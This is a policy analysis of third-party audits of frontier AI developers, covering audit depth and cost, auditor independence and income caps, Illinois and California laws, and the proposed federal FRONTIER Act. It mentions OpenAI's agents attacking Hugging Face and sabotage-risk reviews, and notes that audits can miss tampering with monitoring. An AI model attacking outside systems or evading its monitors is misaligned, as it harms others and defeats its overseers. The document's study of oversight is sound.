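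The charts of interchangeable packages show the best of the 64 runs, which the researchers picked using the test data, so they probably overstate the auditor's performance. Finding an exchange rate also requires full access and known right answers, which a real auditor doesn't have. Laboratory measurements could still help in negotiations. Queries and computing cost money, which whoever funds the audit can supply, while giving access means the developer gives up some secrecy. A developer that refuses access could offer more queries instead, which would be useful in an audit of group differences but worthless for detecting swapped responses.

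### The price of more assurance

Brundage and colleagues attach rough prices to their four assurance levels. The table sets them beside what the auditor sees and could still miss.

| Level | Usual length | What the auditor sees | What the auditor could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, some internal documents | Differences between documents and practice, undisclosed systems | $300,000–$600,000 |
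| 2, moderate | Several months | Partial view inside key models, samples of logs, decision records, staff in several departments | Problems outside the sample, sophisticated fraud | About $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years | All models, training data and relevant internal communications | Tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | The above plus hardware checks and surprise inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

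At level 1, an auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing found no sign that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first audits at this level. At level 2, the auditor repeats a sample of the developer's own tests and checks that the model being tested is the one customers use. At level 3, the auditor has authority to look at anything, and someone other than the developer must pay. At level 4, the auditor borrows from arms-control verification and assumes that the developer may be trying hard to cheat.

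A level 2 audit costs at least 1.7 to 3.3 times as much as a level 1 audit. With $6 million a year, a funder could pay for 10 to 20 audits at level 1 or at most six at level 2. If a level 3 audit cost $3 million a year, the same money would cover two developers. Deeper audits therefore sharply reduce the number of developers a fixed budget can cover, and a law that required audits without specifying a level would let companies buy the cheapest.

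These prices are very uncertain, as Brundage and colleagues say. They are also hard to reconcile with the 2024 staffing estimates. At the $4,000 a day assumed in the earlier flat-fee example, $1 million buys 250 days of work. The low end of the estimate for the four largest testing tasks is 40 person-months, which is about 800 working days, or $3.2 million. Either a level 2 audit leaves out much of that testing or its price will often be well above $1 million.

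In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought level 2 could be ready by mid-2026, given enough investment in protecting developers' secrets and standardising methods. They thought level 3 might follow in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027. The six-day investigation at OpenAI's offices after the Hugging Face breach was shorter than even a typical level 1 engagement.

### Income caps when clients are few

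Other professions limit how much of an auditor's income may come from one client. The usual threshold is 10% or 15% of the firm's annual fees. If an auditor has n clients that all pay the same, each provides 1/n of its income, so a cap of k requires

n ≥ 1/k.

Under a 15% cap the auditor needs at least seven clients, since six would each provide 16.7%. Under a 10% cap it needs ten.

There may not be that many frontier developers. When Brundage and colleagues compared companies' safety policies, they named seven: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, xAI, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. If each hired one auditor and paid the same fee, a firm living on this work alone would need all seven as clients to satisfy a 15% cap, leaving none for a competitor. Losing one client would put the firm over the limit. Even with all seven, it would exceed a 10% cap. Adding Mistral and the leading Chinese developers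 would raise the number of possible clients, but these companies have made less use of outside evaluators, and some might not accept an American or British one.

Several specialised evaluators could each work for all seven developers, with one testing for biological risks and another for cyber risks. More than one evaluator could then comply, but each would have to keep every developer happy, which is contrary to the purpose of an independence rule.

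Unequal fees make the cap harder to meet. If the largest client pays F, the auditor needs other income of at least

F(1 − k)/k.

To take on a $1 million audit, an auditor would need about $5.7 million of other income under a 15% cap and $9 million under a 10% cap. If all of that came from level 1 audits at $450,000 each, it would need 13 more audits under the 15% cap or 20 under the 10% cap. A $3 million audit at level 3 would require $17 million of other income under the 15% cap. Deeper audits therefore require larger auditors, so a strict cap favours big firms with many other clients over the specialists who currently know most about frontier models.

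Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher cap, and note that an auditor could stay below the usual thresholds by working for AI companies outside the frontier or by doing other kinds of work. A large accounting firm could easily stay under either cap and hire specialists as subcontractors. But the specialists might then do nearly all the work and still depend on one developer for most of their income, with the accounting firm serving as a front. Brundage and colleagues raise this danger when discussing other conflict-of-interest rules, and suggest requiring lead auditors to sign their findings. A cap could also count income by the developer it originally came from, whichever firm sends the invoice.

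Shares cause a similar problem for individuals. Many frontier AI experts own shares in a company they used to work for, and they may be unable to sell them quickly while the company is private. Excluding all of these experts could leave too few auditors. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit, but let other team members take part if they disclose theirs. Someone who had recently left a developer could do a narrow technical task as a subcontractor instead of leading the audit.

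### Embedded evaluators and the White House accord

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer and sees much more than an ordinary outside tester. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for such evaluators and committed his company to accepting them without waiting for others. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match the commitment, according to the news agency ANI.

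Goyal and colleagues describe a choice between a few embedded evaluators with extensive access and a larger group of outside auditors with more independence but less access. Their experiments suggest that embedding evaluators would help most with tasks such as catching manipulated responses, where no amount of outside testing made up for missing access. It would help less with questions that an auditor can answer by examining enough of a model's outputs.

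Embedding evaluators in companies would take a noticeable part of the workforce. If Anthropic and OpenAI each took ten full-time evaluators, those twenty people would equal Apollo Research's staff at the start of 2026. Both companies were already among the most examined developers, and unless the field grows, some of the time spent examining them in more depth would come from work on other companies.

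Independence would depend on who selects the evaluators, who pays them and whether they can publish without the host's consent. An evaluator paid only by the host gets 100% of its income from the host, far above any cap. If an organisation of 50 people sent five to one developer, and the developer paid for their time, about 10% of the organisation's income might come from that developer. The five could still grow close to the people they worked beside, as inspectors have done in other fields, so the organisation would have to rotate them and train replacements.

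The White House accord includes more companies but commits them to giving less access. President Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that it covers internal controls, a board committee and an external auditor. Trump described it as morally binding, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, according to NDTV Profit.

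Meta and xAI are among the signatories, so an audit under the accord could reach developers that had used outside evaluators less consistently. But a promise to have an external auditor does not set the depth of the audit, and a company could meet it with a review of its paperwork. If each company hires and pays its own auditor, the incentives will be the same as in the hired-auditor regime described earlier, but with no regulator to question a weak report. The small number of clients would also remain a problem, because an auditor that worked for all six signatories at equal fees and had no other income would still exceed a 15% cap.

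## Illinois and California: one state orders audits, the other registers auditors

From January 2028, Illinois will require the largest AI developers to have an outside audit every year. California passed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026, two months after the governor of Illinois signed his state's law. The California laws set conditions for auditors but do not require any company to hire one.

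### What an Illinois auditor checks

The Illinois Act (SB 315) requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and update it every year. According to LegiScan's summary of the bill, *IL SB0315* (2026), the topics it must cover include how the developer assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, handles cybersecurity, uses outside evaluators and addresses the risks of models it runs internally. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the yearly audit as a check on the developer's compliance, so the framework largely determines what the auditor looks for.

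Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test whether each new model can help someone build biological weapons, and to delay the release if the model scores above 20%. An auditor can check whether the developer ran the test before the release and how it responded to the score. Confirming that the developer kept its promise does not establish that 20% was a safe limit.

A developer that promises less also gives the auditor less to check. If checking one commitment takes 5 days, a developer with 40 specific commitments needs a 200-day audit, while one with 10 needs 50 days, even if it is training the more dangerous model. The list of compulsory topics limits this, but a developer can cover a topic in words too vague to test. For example, a promise to use outside evaluators "where appropriate" is almost impossible to break. EY had a similar problem when it audited Facebook, and it left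 Meta to define the vague terms in the EU rules.

Audits could make frameworks vaguer, since an auditor can catch a developer breaking a specific promise much more easily than a general one. But frameworks are public, so a developer that deleted its firmest commitments just before its first audit would face questions from journalists, customers and its own staff.

The Act also sets rules on who can access the audit results, how long to keep them and what to publish, according to LegiScan. Such rules matter because the full report and the public version can differ a great deal. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that never became law, would have required the developer to keep an unredacted copy and show it to the state's attorney general on request, according to the bill database LegiPlex. An official who sees a full report only on request has to know beforehand which developer to worry about,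 while one who receives every report can compare them and would notice if one auditor spent far less effort than the rest.

As in the EU, the developer picks and pays the auditor. The bans on financial interests and result-based fees don't stop the developer from shopping for an auditor likely to give a favorable opinion.

### One audit per company, whatever the risk

The law requires one audit a year for each covered company, so a developer that releases one cautious model is audited as often as a developer that releases ten models. If both audits take 250 days, the first developer's model gets all 250 days, while the second developer's models get an average of 25 days each. The auditor can spend more time on the riskiest model, but only within the terms of the compliance check.

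Illinois will collect information that could help identify which developers need closer auditing. According to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026), developers must regularly send the state's emergency management agency summaries of the risks from their internal use of frontier models. They must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. A regulator using risk-based selection would order a deeper audit of a developer with several such incidents, but the Illinois timetable requires an audit once a year whether or not a developer has had any.

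Only developers that have passed both 10^26 training operations and $500 million in annual revenue must be audited. A developer that trained an extremely capable model but sold almost nothing would be exempt unless its affiliates brought in enough money. Safe Superintelligence could be in that position. A company that trained a dangerous model with 8 × 10^25 operations would also be exempt, whatever its revenue. The revenue test spares small companies an expensive duty and seems a reasonable way to identify which developers can afford an audit, but it doesn't seem to be a good measure of whether their models need one.

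### How many auditors the Illinois law needs

The seven frontier developers listed earlier are likely to pass both thresholds. Others may join them, such as Nvidia or large foreign developers that do business in the state, so the table also shows results for a total of 12 developers. The table uses audit lengths of 100 and 250 days, as in the earlier flat-fee example, and a work year of 220 days per auditor.

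| Covered developers | Days per audit | Total days per year | Full-time auditors | Fees at $4,000 a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 100 | 700 | 3 | $2.8 million |
| 7 | 250 | 1,750 | 8 | $7 million |
| 12 | 100 | 1,200 | 5 | $4.8 million |
| 12 | 250 | 3,000 | 14 | $12 million |

Even the workload in the last row would occupy less than 5% of a workforce of 300. The Illinois law on its own therefore shouldn't exhaust the supply of auditors, though it could cause local shortages. If all seven developers left an audit of 250 person-days to the last three months of the year, as many listed companies do with their accounts, the work would need about 32 people at once. Each audit also needs a mix of specialists, and some of them will have conflicts of interest.

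The depth of an audit affects demand for auditors much more than the number of companies does. Stein and colleagues put the four largest testing tasks at 40 to 400 person-months per model. At that rate, one round of tests at each of the seven developers would take between 5,600 and 56,000 person-days, or roughly 25 to 255 full-time staff. At the upper end, Illinois would need most of the people in the field. A compliance check does not require tests on that scale, which is largely why the law is feasible.

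### Why New York and California dropped their audits

Illinois was the third state to pass a law on frontier AI. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the law closely follows the definitions and thresholds in California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act. All three laws require developers to publish frameworks and report incidents. The main difference is that Illinois also requires audits.

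Legislators in both other states had considered an audit requirement. California's SB 1047 would have required yearly outside audits from January 2026, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it was not based on an empirical analysis of how AI was developing. He then convened a group of experts, whose final report of June 2025 became the basis for SB 53. In *SB 53*, an analysis for legislators, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee calls the new bill narrower than SB 1047 and describes its approach as light-touch, relying on transparency to keep developers accountable. A draft of SB 53 from the summer of 2025 still required yearly audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the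 final vote.

The veto probably explains much of this. A sponsor who wanted Newsom's signature had good reason to drop the bill's most demanding duty, especially one that depended on a profession that barely existed. The experts had concluded that the AI industry needed independent evaluation, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. An early draft of New York's RAISE Act also required yearly audits, but legislators removed them. The state's later amendments brought the act close to SB 53, so New York had even less reason to restore a duty that California had rejected.

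The Illinois legislature finished work on its bill in May 2026, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Newsom changed his position only after that attack and other incidents had alarmed the public.

### Compulsory registration in California

California is the first US state to regulate who may conduct AI audits, according to a law firm's note republished on Mondaq. The enacted law, *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026), applies to audits of the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI model needs to comply with state law. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct such an audit without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency.

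To register, an auditor submits its contact details, any certifications, a description of its services and a standard operating procedure that names the standards it applies. It also pays a yearly fee that may not exceed the reasonable cost of running the scheme. The law requires no examination or minimum experience, so a firm with three employees can register about as easily as one of the Big Four. This keeps the market open while auditors are scarce, but it also lets in firms that compete mainly on price. The agency must state on its website that registration is not an endorsement, but clients may see only the registration number, which auditors must print on all their advertising.

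Most of the control over auditors comes after they register. Anyone can report an auditor for misconduct through the agency's website, and auditors may not punish employees who do so. The agency may investigate and can remove an auditor from the registry after giving it a chance to contest the decision or fix the problem. Unlike the accounting oversight board, which regularly inspects audit firms, the agency has no duty to review audits that nobody has complained about.

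The audit report must cover the scope, the evidence, any deficiencies and whether the company followed its own safety rules. It must also list anything the auditor could not examine, including gaps in access, so that a reader can tell a clean result from one the auditor reached without seeing the model. But the auditor gives the report to the audited company, and the law does not require anyone to publish it or file it with the state. Californians will be able to look up every registered auditor but not which developers have had an audit. Job seekers in New York City similarly cannot tell which employers have skipped their required audits.

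Much current work may fall outside the registration rule. An organisation that measures how well a model carries out cyberattacks, but gives no view on whether the developer's controls comply with state law, probably does not need to register. An earlier version of the companion bill, SB 813, defined a covered audit as one that assesses whether a model meets minimum requirements for safety, reliability or security. Legislators replaced this with the definition based on internal controls. The change spares small research groups some paperwork but leaves much of the testing of dangerous capabilities outside the new conflict-of-interest rules.

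Audits for Illinois may be exempt too. Auditors have to list the California laws they audit under, which suggests that "state law" means California law. AB 1405 also does not affect audits under other statutes that come into operation before it does. A developer may still want one audit to cover its compliance in both states, because the states require such similar frameworks. Its auditor would then have to register in California.

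### Conflict rules in a small profession

AB 1405 bars an audit if the auditor has a financial, business, employment or other relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. A reasonable fee from the audited company does not count, so companies can pay their own auditors. The rule is flexible, and the auditor is the first to judge whether it complies. A non-profit evaluator whose major donor owns a large stake in one developer would be a hard case, and the evaluator could well decide in its own favour.

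Auditors also may not evaluate their own work, including any test or safeguard they helped design or run for the company. This could exclude the organisations that know a developer best. If five evaluators have the skills to audit controls on biological risks, and a developer has hired three of them to build its pre-release tests, only two could audit those tests.

The rule on former staff bars auditors only from assigning people who, in the past 12 months, worked for the audited company in a job with material responsibility for what the audit examines. An engineer who left a developer's biological-risk team in March 2029 could not audit that team's controls until March 2030, but could audit a rival's immediately. Someone who left the same developer's advertising department could also join the audit of those controls immediately.

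An earlier, much stricter version of the bill barred auditors from auditing any company that had employed them in any capacity in the previous 12 months, and from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final law bans job talks only while a person is taking part in the audit, so someone can sign a favourable report and ask the developer for a job as soon as the audit ends.

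Because the field has only a few hundred specialists, there is a good case for letting developers' former staff work as auditors after a year. Dropping the ban on auditors taking jobs with clients later is harder to defend. The ban might have discouraged some people from becoming auditors, but an auditor who hopes to work for a client has a reason to go easy on it. Owning shares in a former employer may still keep some people out of auditing for much longer than 12 months.

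### Separate rules for accountants

Licensed accountants must also register. But the law treats them as meeting its rules on independence and report content if their report covers the required subjects and they follow their profession's standards, such as the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants' code of conduct. If the agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, it notifies their licensing body, the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates and reports back.

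The exception saves accounting firms from following two sets of rules on the same subject, and the existing standards are detailed and familiar to courts. A specialist AI evaluator has to interpret new rules that nobody has tested yet. The exception therefore favours the Big Four, which already dominate platform audits in Europe.

Accountants know how to examine controls and keep evidence, which suits a compliance audit, but their training does not cover testing whether a model can help someone make a weapon. Their professional standards require them to be competent for the job, so a firm would have to hire or subcontract specialists. California's exception could therefore move scarce experts from independent evaluators to accounting firms without increasing the total number of experts.

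### Voluntary status as an independent verification organization

The second law, SB 813, creates a higher tier. The Government Operations Agency can designate an auditor as an independent verification organization (IVO) if the auditor demonstrates expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. According to the text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the agency is to consider an applicant's methods, technical staff, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies it assesses. An IVO may charge those companies market rates but may not link its pay to the result.

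Established evaluators with secure systems and a published method are the most likely to qualify. The agency can suspend an IVO for cybersecurity lapses, among other things, and a small group may struggle to afford strong protection for a frontier developer's secrets. The agency must also consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers understand the systems, but they will help decide who is fit to assess their employers.

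Designation as an IVO does not guarantee any work, because SB 813 states that no company needs to hire an IVO or undergo an audit to develop or use AI in California. Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic and investment organisation set up by eBay's founder, nevertheless supported the two bills in a letter as complementary parts of a durable framework. According to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026), the California bill originated with Fathom, an organisation that promotes the use of IVOs.

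SB 813 also calls for the agency to avoid duplication, for instance by accepting earlier audits that met substantially similar requirements. According to the note on Mondaq, this should save money for companies already audited under general standards such as ISO 42001, which covers how an organisation manages AI, but acceptance will not be automatic and someone has to check for gaps. It is uncertain how much the clause will achieve, because its section deals mainly with designating IVOs.

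If California later made audits compulsory, accepting the same audit in both states could save scarce time. Separate 250-day audits of seven developers in each state would take 3,500 days a year, while shared audits would take 1,750. But any weakness in a shared audit would affect both states. A state might also accept a general certificate in place of work that nobody had done, since the certificate may describe a company's procedures even if nobody has tested the company's most capable model.

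### The weight of an audit in court

A developer's main legal reason to volunteer for an audit is the possibility of a lawsuit. Under SB 813, an audit that followed a recognised standard is relevant to a claim that an AI system caused harm, but does not decide it.

Earlier versions offered developers far more legal protection. Under one, certification by a state-approved private body would have been a full defence against claims for personal injury or property damage. Under the next, the court would have presumed that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. Legislators then dropped the special protection.

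An example with invented numbers shows how this affects demand. Suppose a developer faces a 2% chance each year of losing a $100 million lawsuit, an expected cost of $2 million. An audit that provided a full defence would save nearly all of that. One that created a presumption of reasonable care would save $1 million if it halved the risk, and one that counted only as evidence would save $200,000 if it lowered the risk by a tenth. An audit at Brundage and colleagues' lowest assurance level, at about $450,000, would pay for itself in the first two cases but not in the third.

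The weaker rule will therefore probably lead to fewer voluntary audits. It also makes a lenient auditor less valuable, because a developer no longer wins the case just by having a favourable report. Under a full defence, a developer could have saved millions by finding one certifier willing to approve a risky model.

An audit can also harm a developer's case. The report must list deficiencies, and the auditor must keep it for at least 10 years. A lawyer for an injured person could use it to show that the developer knew of a problem and ignored it. As with New York's hiring audits, the companies most willing to volunteer are likely to be those that expect a good result. Investors may offset this somewhat, since the note on Mondaq advises them to ask whether a company has been audited before they invest.

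### The governor's order and the registry date

Newsom signed both bills on 9 September 2026, and on 18 September he ordered state agencies to implement them sooner (Executive Order N-9-26). The note on Mondaq gives two dates for the auditor registry, 1 May 2027 in the main text and 1 December 2027 in the list of deadlines. December is almost certainly correct, because Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* separately reports a deadline of 1 May for the IVO criteria and 1 December for the main work on the registry. The note's main text seems to give the criteria deadline for the registry by mistake.

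| Step | Date in the law | Date in the order |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the requirements for IVOs | 1 January 2028 | 1 May 2027 |
| Open the auditor registry | 1 January 2029 | 1 December 2027 |
| Ban unregistered auditors | 1 January 2029 | No change |

The registry should therefore open a month before the Illinois audit duty begins. Registration will be voluntary for the following 13 months. Developers choosing an auditor for Illinois could use the registry to see who offers audits, although they will learn little about an auditor's quality from a listing.

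### The November recommendations and embedded verifiers

The order also asked for advice by 16 November on stronger laws. TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI* reported that one question was whether frontier developers should have to host an IVO on site for regular audits and evaluations. Another was whether an outside verifier should check the frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that developers already have to produce.

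The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, is dated 16 November, and Newsom released it two days later. Its four outside advisers included Gillian Hadfield, who co-proposed the comprehension audits described earlier. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that developers would need independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, licensed IVOs would carry out ongoing assessments with sufficient access to the models and give state regulators their unredacted findings.

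Verifiers could hardly do all this in a few visits a year, so the proposal seems to imply some kind of embedding. But these accounts and the one by CalMatters mention no duty to station verifiers inside a developer's offices. Placing five full-time verifiers at each of the seven developers would take 35 people, more than four times as many as a yearly 250-day audit of each would need.

The existing rules were not written for embedded staff. The criteria for IVOs include no operational dependence on the company being assessed, but people who work in a developer's building and on its computers depend on it every day. The ban on job talks during an audit would last for the whole posting, but there is no ban on later jobs, so an embedded verifier could accept one with the host the day after leaving. Longer postings would make this gap more of a problem.

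Two other recommendations concern independence. The state would license IVOs and could revoke a licence if one lost its independence or expertise. It would also consider assigning auditors itself instead of letting AI companies hire them. According to CalMatters, Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing that evaluators feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers so that the developers keep working with them. State assignment, as in the Gujarat experiment, would remove most of this pressure, though the shortage of qualified evaluators would limit the state's choice.

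The report also proposes a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay their auditors, to fund CalCompute, a public computing project. A 10% surcharge, for example, would add $100,000 to the cost of a $1 million audit and $30,000 to that of a $300,000 one. As long as audits are voluntary, the surcharge would discourage them. Under a mandate without a minimum depth, it would make shallow audits slightly more attractive. A tax on developers' revenue or computing could raise the same money without these effects.

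The most important proposal for the content of audits is to have the state set baseline standards itself. An auditor could then fail a developer for promising too little in its framework, which is difficult under the Illinois compliance check.

None of this is binding. Newsom had suggested a special legislative session in September, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), but new laws will depend on the legislature and on his successor, Xavier Becerra. CalMatters quotes Becerra as promising to act quickly on two other parts of the report, incident reporting and emergency shutdown powers. Anthropic welcomed the discussion of independent evaluation but did not endorse every proposal.

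Connecticut has chosen a smaller pilot with up to five IVOs. The state can supervise five organisations closely and compare their methods before it expands the scheme. But with so few, a developer may have no choice of verifier for some work.

### Arguments over the two approaches

Supporters of the Illinois law argue that developers should not be the only judges of whether they keep their promises. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification. An audit can reveal that a company skipped its own tests or released a model against its own rules, and a developer that knows someone will check is less likely to do either. Sceptics can answer that verifying a weak promise adds little safety, which is true when a developer's framework is vague.

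Cost is a weaker objection. A $1 million audit would equal 0.2% of revenue for the smallest developer the law covers. For the smallest listed companies that followed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act's controls rule in 2004, the median share was more than 1%. The larger burden may fall on the developer's own safety staff, who have to collect records and answer questions. If the audit is shallow, those staff might have done more good by testing models.

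Levi and colleagues point out that the Illinois law adds to a patchwork of state laws. A developer that operates nationally could eventually face several audits of the same framework, which would waste its time and the auditors'. The three states' laws are similarly worded, which reduces the problem, and Illinois also bars its cities and counties from adding their own AI rules. States could reduce it further by agreeing to accept each other's audits, unless Congress replaces the state laws.

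California's laws are open to the opposite complaint, that a register of auditors achieves little if nobody has to hire one. CIO Dive notes that companies could already seek outside testing. The best argument for registering auditors before requiring audits is that it avoids the EU's mistake with medical devices, where stricter rules took effect before there were enough certifiers. But a firm is unlikely to train staff for work that may never come, and for now most of the guaranteed demand is in Illinois, where it might employ only 3 to 14 people.

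Some critics also want auditors to examine other harms. CalMatters notes that the November report covers only catastrophic risks, not discrimination, job losses or harm to children. Its coauthors reply that a system of accredited auditors for catastrophic risk will make it easier to assess other harms later. The licensing procedures and conflict-of-interest rules could carry over, but most of the expertise would not, because someone who can judge whether a model helps with a cyberattack may know little about testing hiring software for bias.

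## The federal FRONTIER Act and the dispute over who should pay

A bill in Congress would require a yearly audit like the one in Illinois across the United States and add a deeper examination for the richest developers. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in the House on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), licensed IVOs would judge whether the richest developers' safety measures are good enough, which an Illinois auditor does not have to do. The bill does not specify who would pay the IVOs, but developers would hire them and so would almost certainly pay them. Critics want the money to come from elsewhere.

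### Three tiers of developer

The bill applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. It sorts them by revenue and AI spending over the past 36 months, including those of affiliates.

| Tier | Revenue | AI development spending | Outside examination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | None |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Yearly compliance audit |
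| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Yearly compliance audit and continuing assessment by an IVO |

A developer that earned $60 million and spent $3 billion over three years would need a yearly audit under this bill, but the Illinois law would exempt it. Both would exempt a developer with no revenue, even if it had spent $20 billion, so Safe Superintelligence might still avoid the audits.

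The computing threshold includes later training, such as fine-tuning, which partly answers the complaint that the computing used in initial training has become a worse guide to risk. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would run the system and could raise the thresholds but not lower them. If developers learned to train equally dangerous models with a fifth of the computing, a model that takes 4 × 10^26 operations today would take 8 × 10^25, and its developer could fall outside the law.

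### Compliance and adequacy

The yearly auditor would check whether a developer follows its own safety framework. The required report is much like the one in Illinois. In the earlier example, a developer promised to delay any model that scored above 20% on a biological-weapons test. The yearly auditor would check only whether the developer had kept that promise. An IVO would also have to judge whether 20% was a safe limit, and could recommend a lower one.

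The IVO would apply the FRONTIER Act's standard of "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which a developer meets if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage.

Suppose a model should bring $50 billion in benefits but has a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model passes, even if a $1 billion safeguard could halve the risk and save an expected $5 billion, because the definition compares a model's total benefits with its total risk. An IVO that estimated the chance at 6% would calculate an expected loss of $60 billion and fail the same model. Two honest IVOs could easily disagree, because nobody can measure such a probability precisely.

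The IVO would report to the Under Secretary and the developer simultaneously, at least every six months and more often if it thought the risks called for it. If new information undermined an earlier finding, the IVO would have seven days to report that. It would also cover models the developer uses only internally, which outside evaluators seldom see now.

The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time, for instance after an incident or to reproduce an IVO's findings. These repeat assessments would work like the back-checks in Gujarat, but the bill doesn't require a minimum number of them or random selection.

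A developer would have 14 days to explain how it would respond to an IVO's recommendations. The bill does not expressly require the developer to carry them out, though Commerce's rules could make some corrections compulsory. If an IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to notify the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend work on the model. Fathom (2026), the organisation behind California's SB 813, welcomed the bill but asked for powers to make companies close gaps earlier.

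### Licences and the verifier's incentives

To get a licence, an organisation would submit a plan describing its tests and methods, its staff's qualifications and any subcontractors. To grant it, the Under Secretary would have to find every part of the plan adequate and the applicant independent of the AI industry. Commerce would have 180 days after the bill became law to write the detailed rules, including those on conflicts of interest and funding disclosure.

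Independence from the AI industry is an odd condition for IVOs, whose income could come entirely from very large AI developers. Commerce would have to decide whether the condition covers only shares and former jobs or also limits how much an IVO can earn from one client. For the yearly audit, the bill bars financial interests and result-based pay, as Illinois does. Its section on IVOs doesn't ban result-based pay, so Commerce would need to add that ban.

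The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if it departed seriously from its plan, lost its independence or used obsolete methods. An IVO would also lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had reported the problem and the developer had failed to act on sound advice. This would give IVOs good reason to report what they find, but it could also lead them to protect themselves by listing every conceivable weakness, which would make the serious ones harder to spot.

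Licensed IVOs would be protected from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless a claimant proved, by clear and convincing evidence, wilful misconduct that caused death or serious physical injury. This protection would let small evaluators examine risky systems without fear of ruin, but it would also remove most of the liability that can make shallow work expensive for a verifier.

That leaves the licence as the main source of discipline, but revoking one could be hard. Arthur Andersen's collapse left large companies with few auditors to choose from, and Commerce might hesitate to remove one of only two or three licensed IVOs.

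### The supply of licensed verifiers

Very large developers would have to hire an IVO within a year after Commerce first licensed one able to take a client. Tying the deadline to an available IVO avoids the worst of the EU's trouble with medical devices. But a single IVO able to take only one client would start the one-year period for every very large developer. Those that could not find an IVO in time would face fines of up to $1 million a day.

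amuse, in *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, an opinion newsletter, warns that a shortage of assessors could keep companies out of the market as effectively as a ban. The thresholds spare young companies the IVO requirement, so the danger is greatest for a developer that has just reached the top tier and has to compete with established rivals for a verifier.

The bill would require GAO to report every year on how many IVOs had licences, whether they could meet demand, what kept new ones out of the market and how independent they were of the AI industry. GAO would warn Congress of a shortage but would not train more auditors. Its first report would be due a year after the bill became law, when few if any IVOs might have started work.

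GAO would also need to consider that a shortage gives verifiers little reason to be lenient, because a verifier with a waiting list can replace a client that leaves. As more verifiers enter the market, developers wait less but can more easily shop around for a lenient verifier.

### The June draft

Obernolte and Trahan had published a much broader draft, the Great American AI Act, on 4 June. They later split it into separate bills for different committees, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that the draft would have had IVOs examine large frontier developers twice a year, and more often on request. The IVOs, licensed by the head of CAISI, the federal institute that tests models, would have checked both compliance and adequacy.

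The July bill moves effort from the middle tier to the top. Suppose there are 12 large developers, 7 of them very large. Two 250-day examinations of each would take 6,000 days a year, or about 27 full-time staff, and the five smaller companies would receive 42% of the effort. Under the July bill, a yearly 250-day audit of all 12 would take about 14 staff. Continuing assessment of the seven very large developers, with five people at each, would take another 35, raising the total to about 49. The five smaller companies would then receive about 12% of the effort.

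The draft reportedly also included $100 million a year in federal funding, while the July bill contains no appropriation. That sum would pay for 100 audits a year at Brundage and colleagues' second assurance level, at $1 million each. A small part of it would pay for officials to read the reports and have some findings reproduced. Without new money, Commerce would have to take staff from other work to do this.

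### The bill's progress

By the beginning of December 2026 the bill had not reached a vote in the House. It went to two committees the day it was introduced. Saxena reported that in September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a vote in December. If Congress does not pass the bill before the new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, the bill will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

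The new Congress may well start from a different version of the bill. Democrats won both chambers in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would add audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement.

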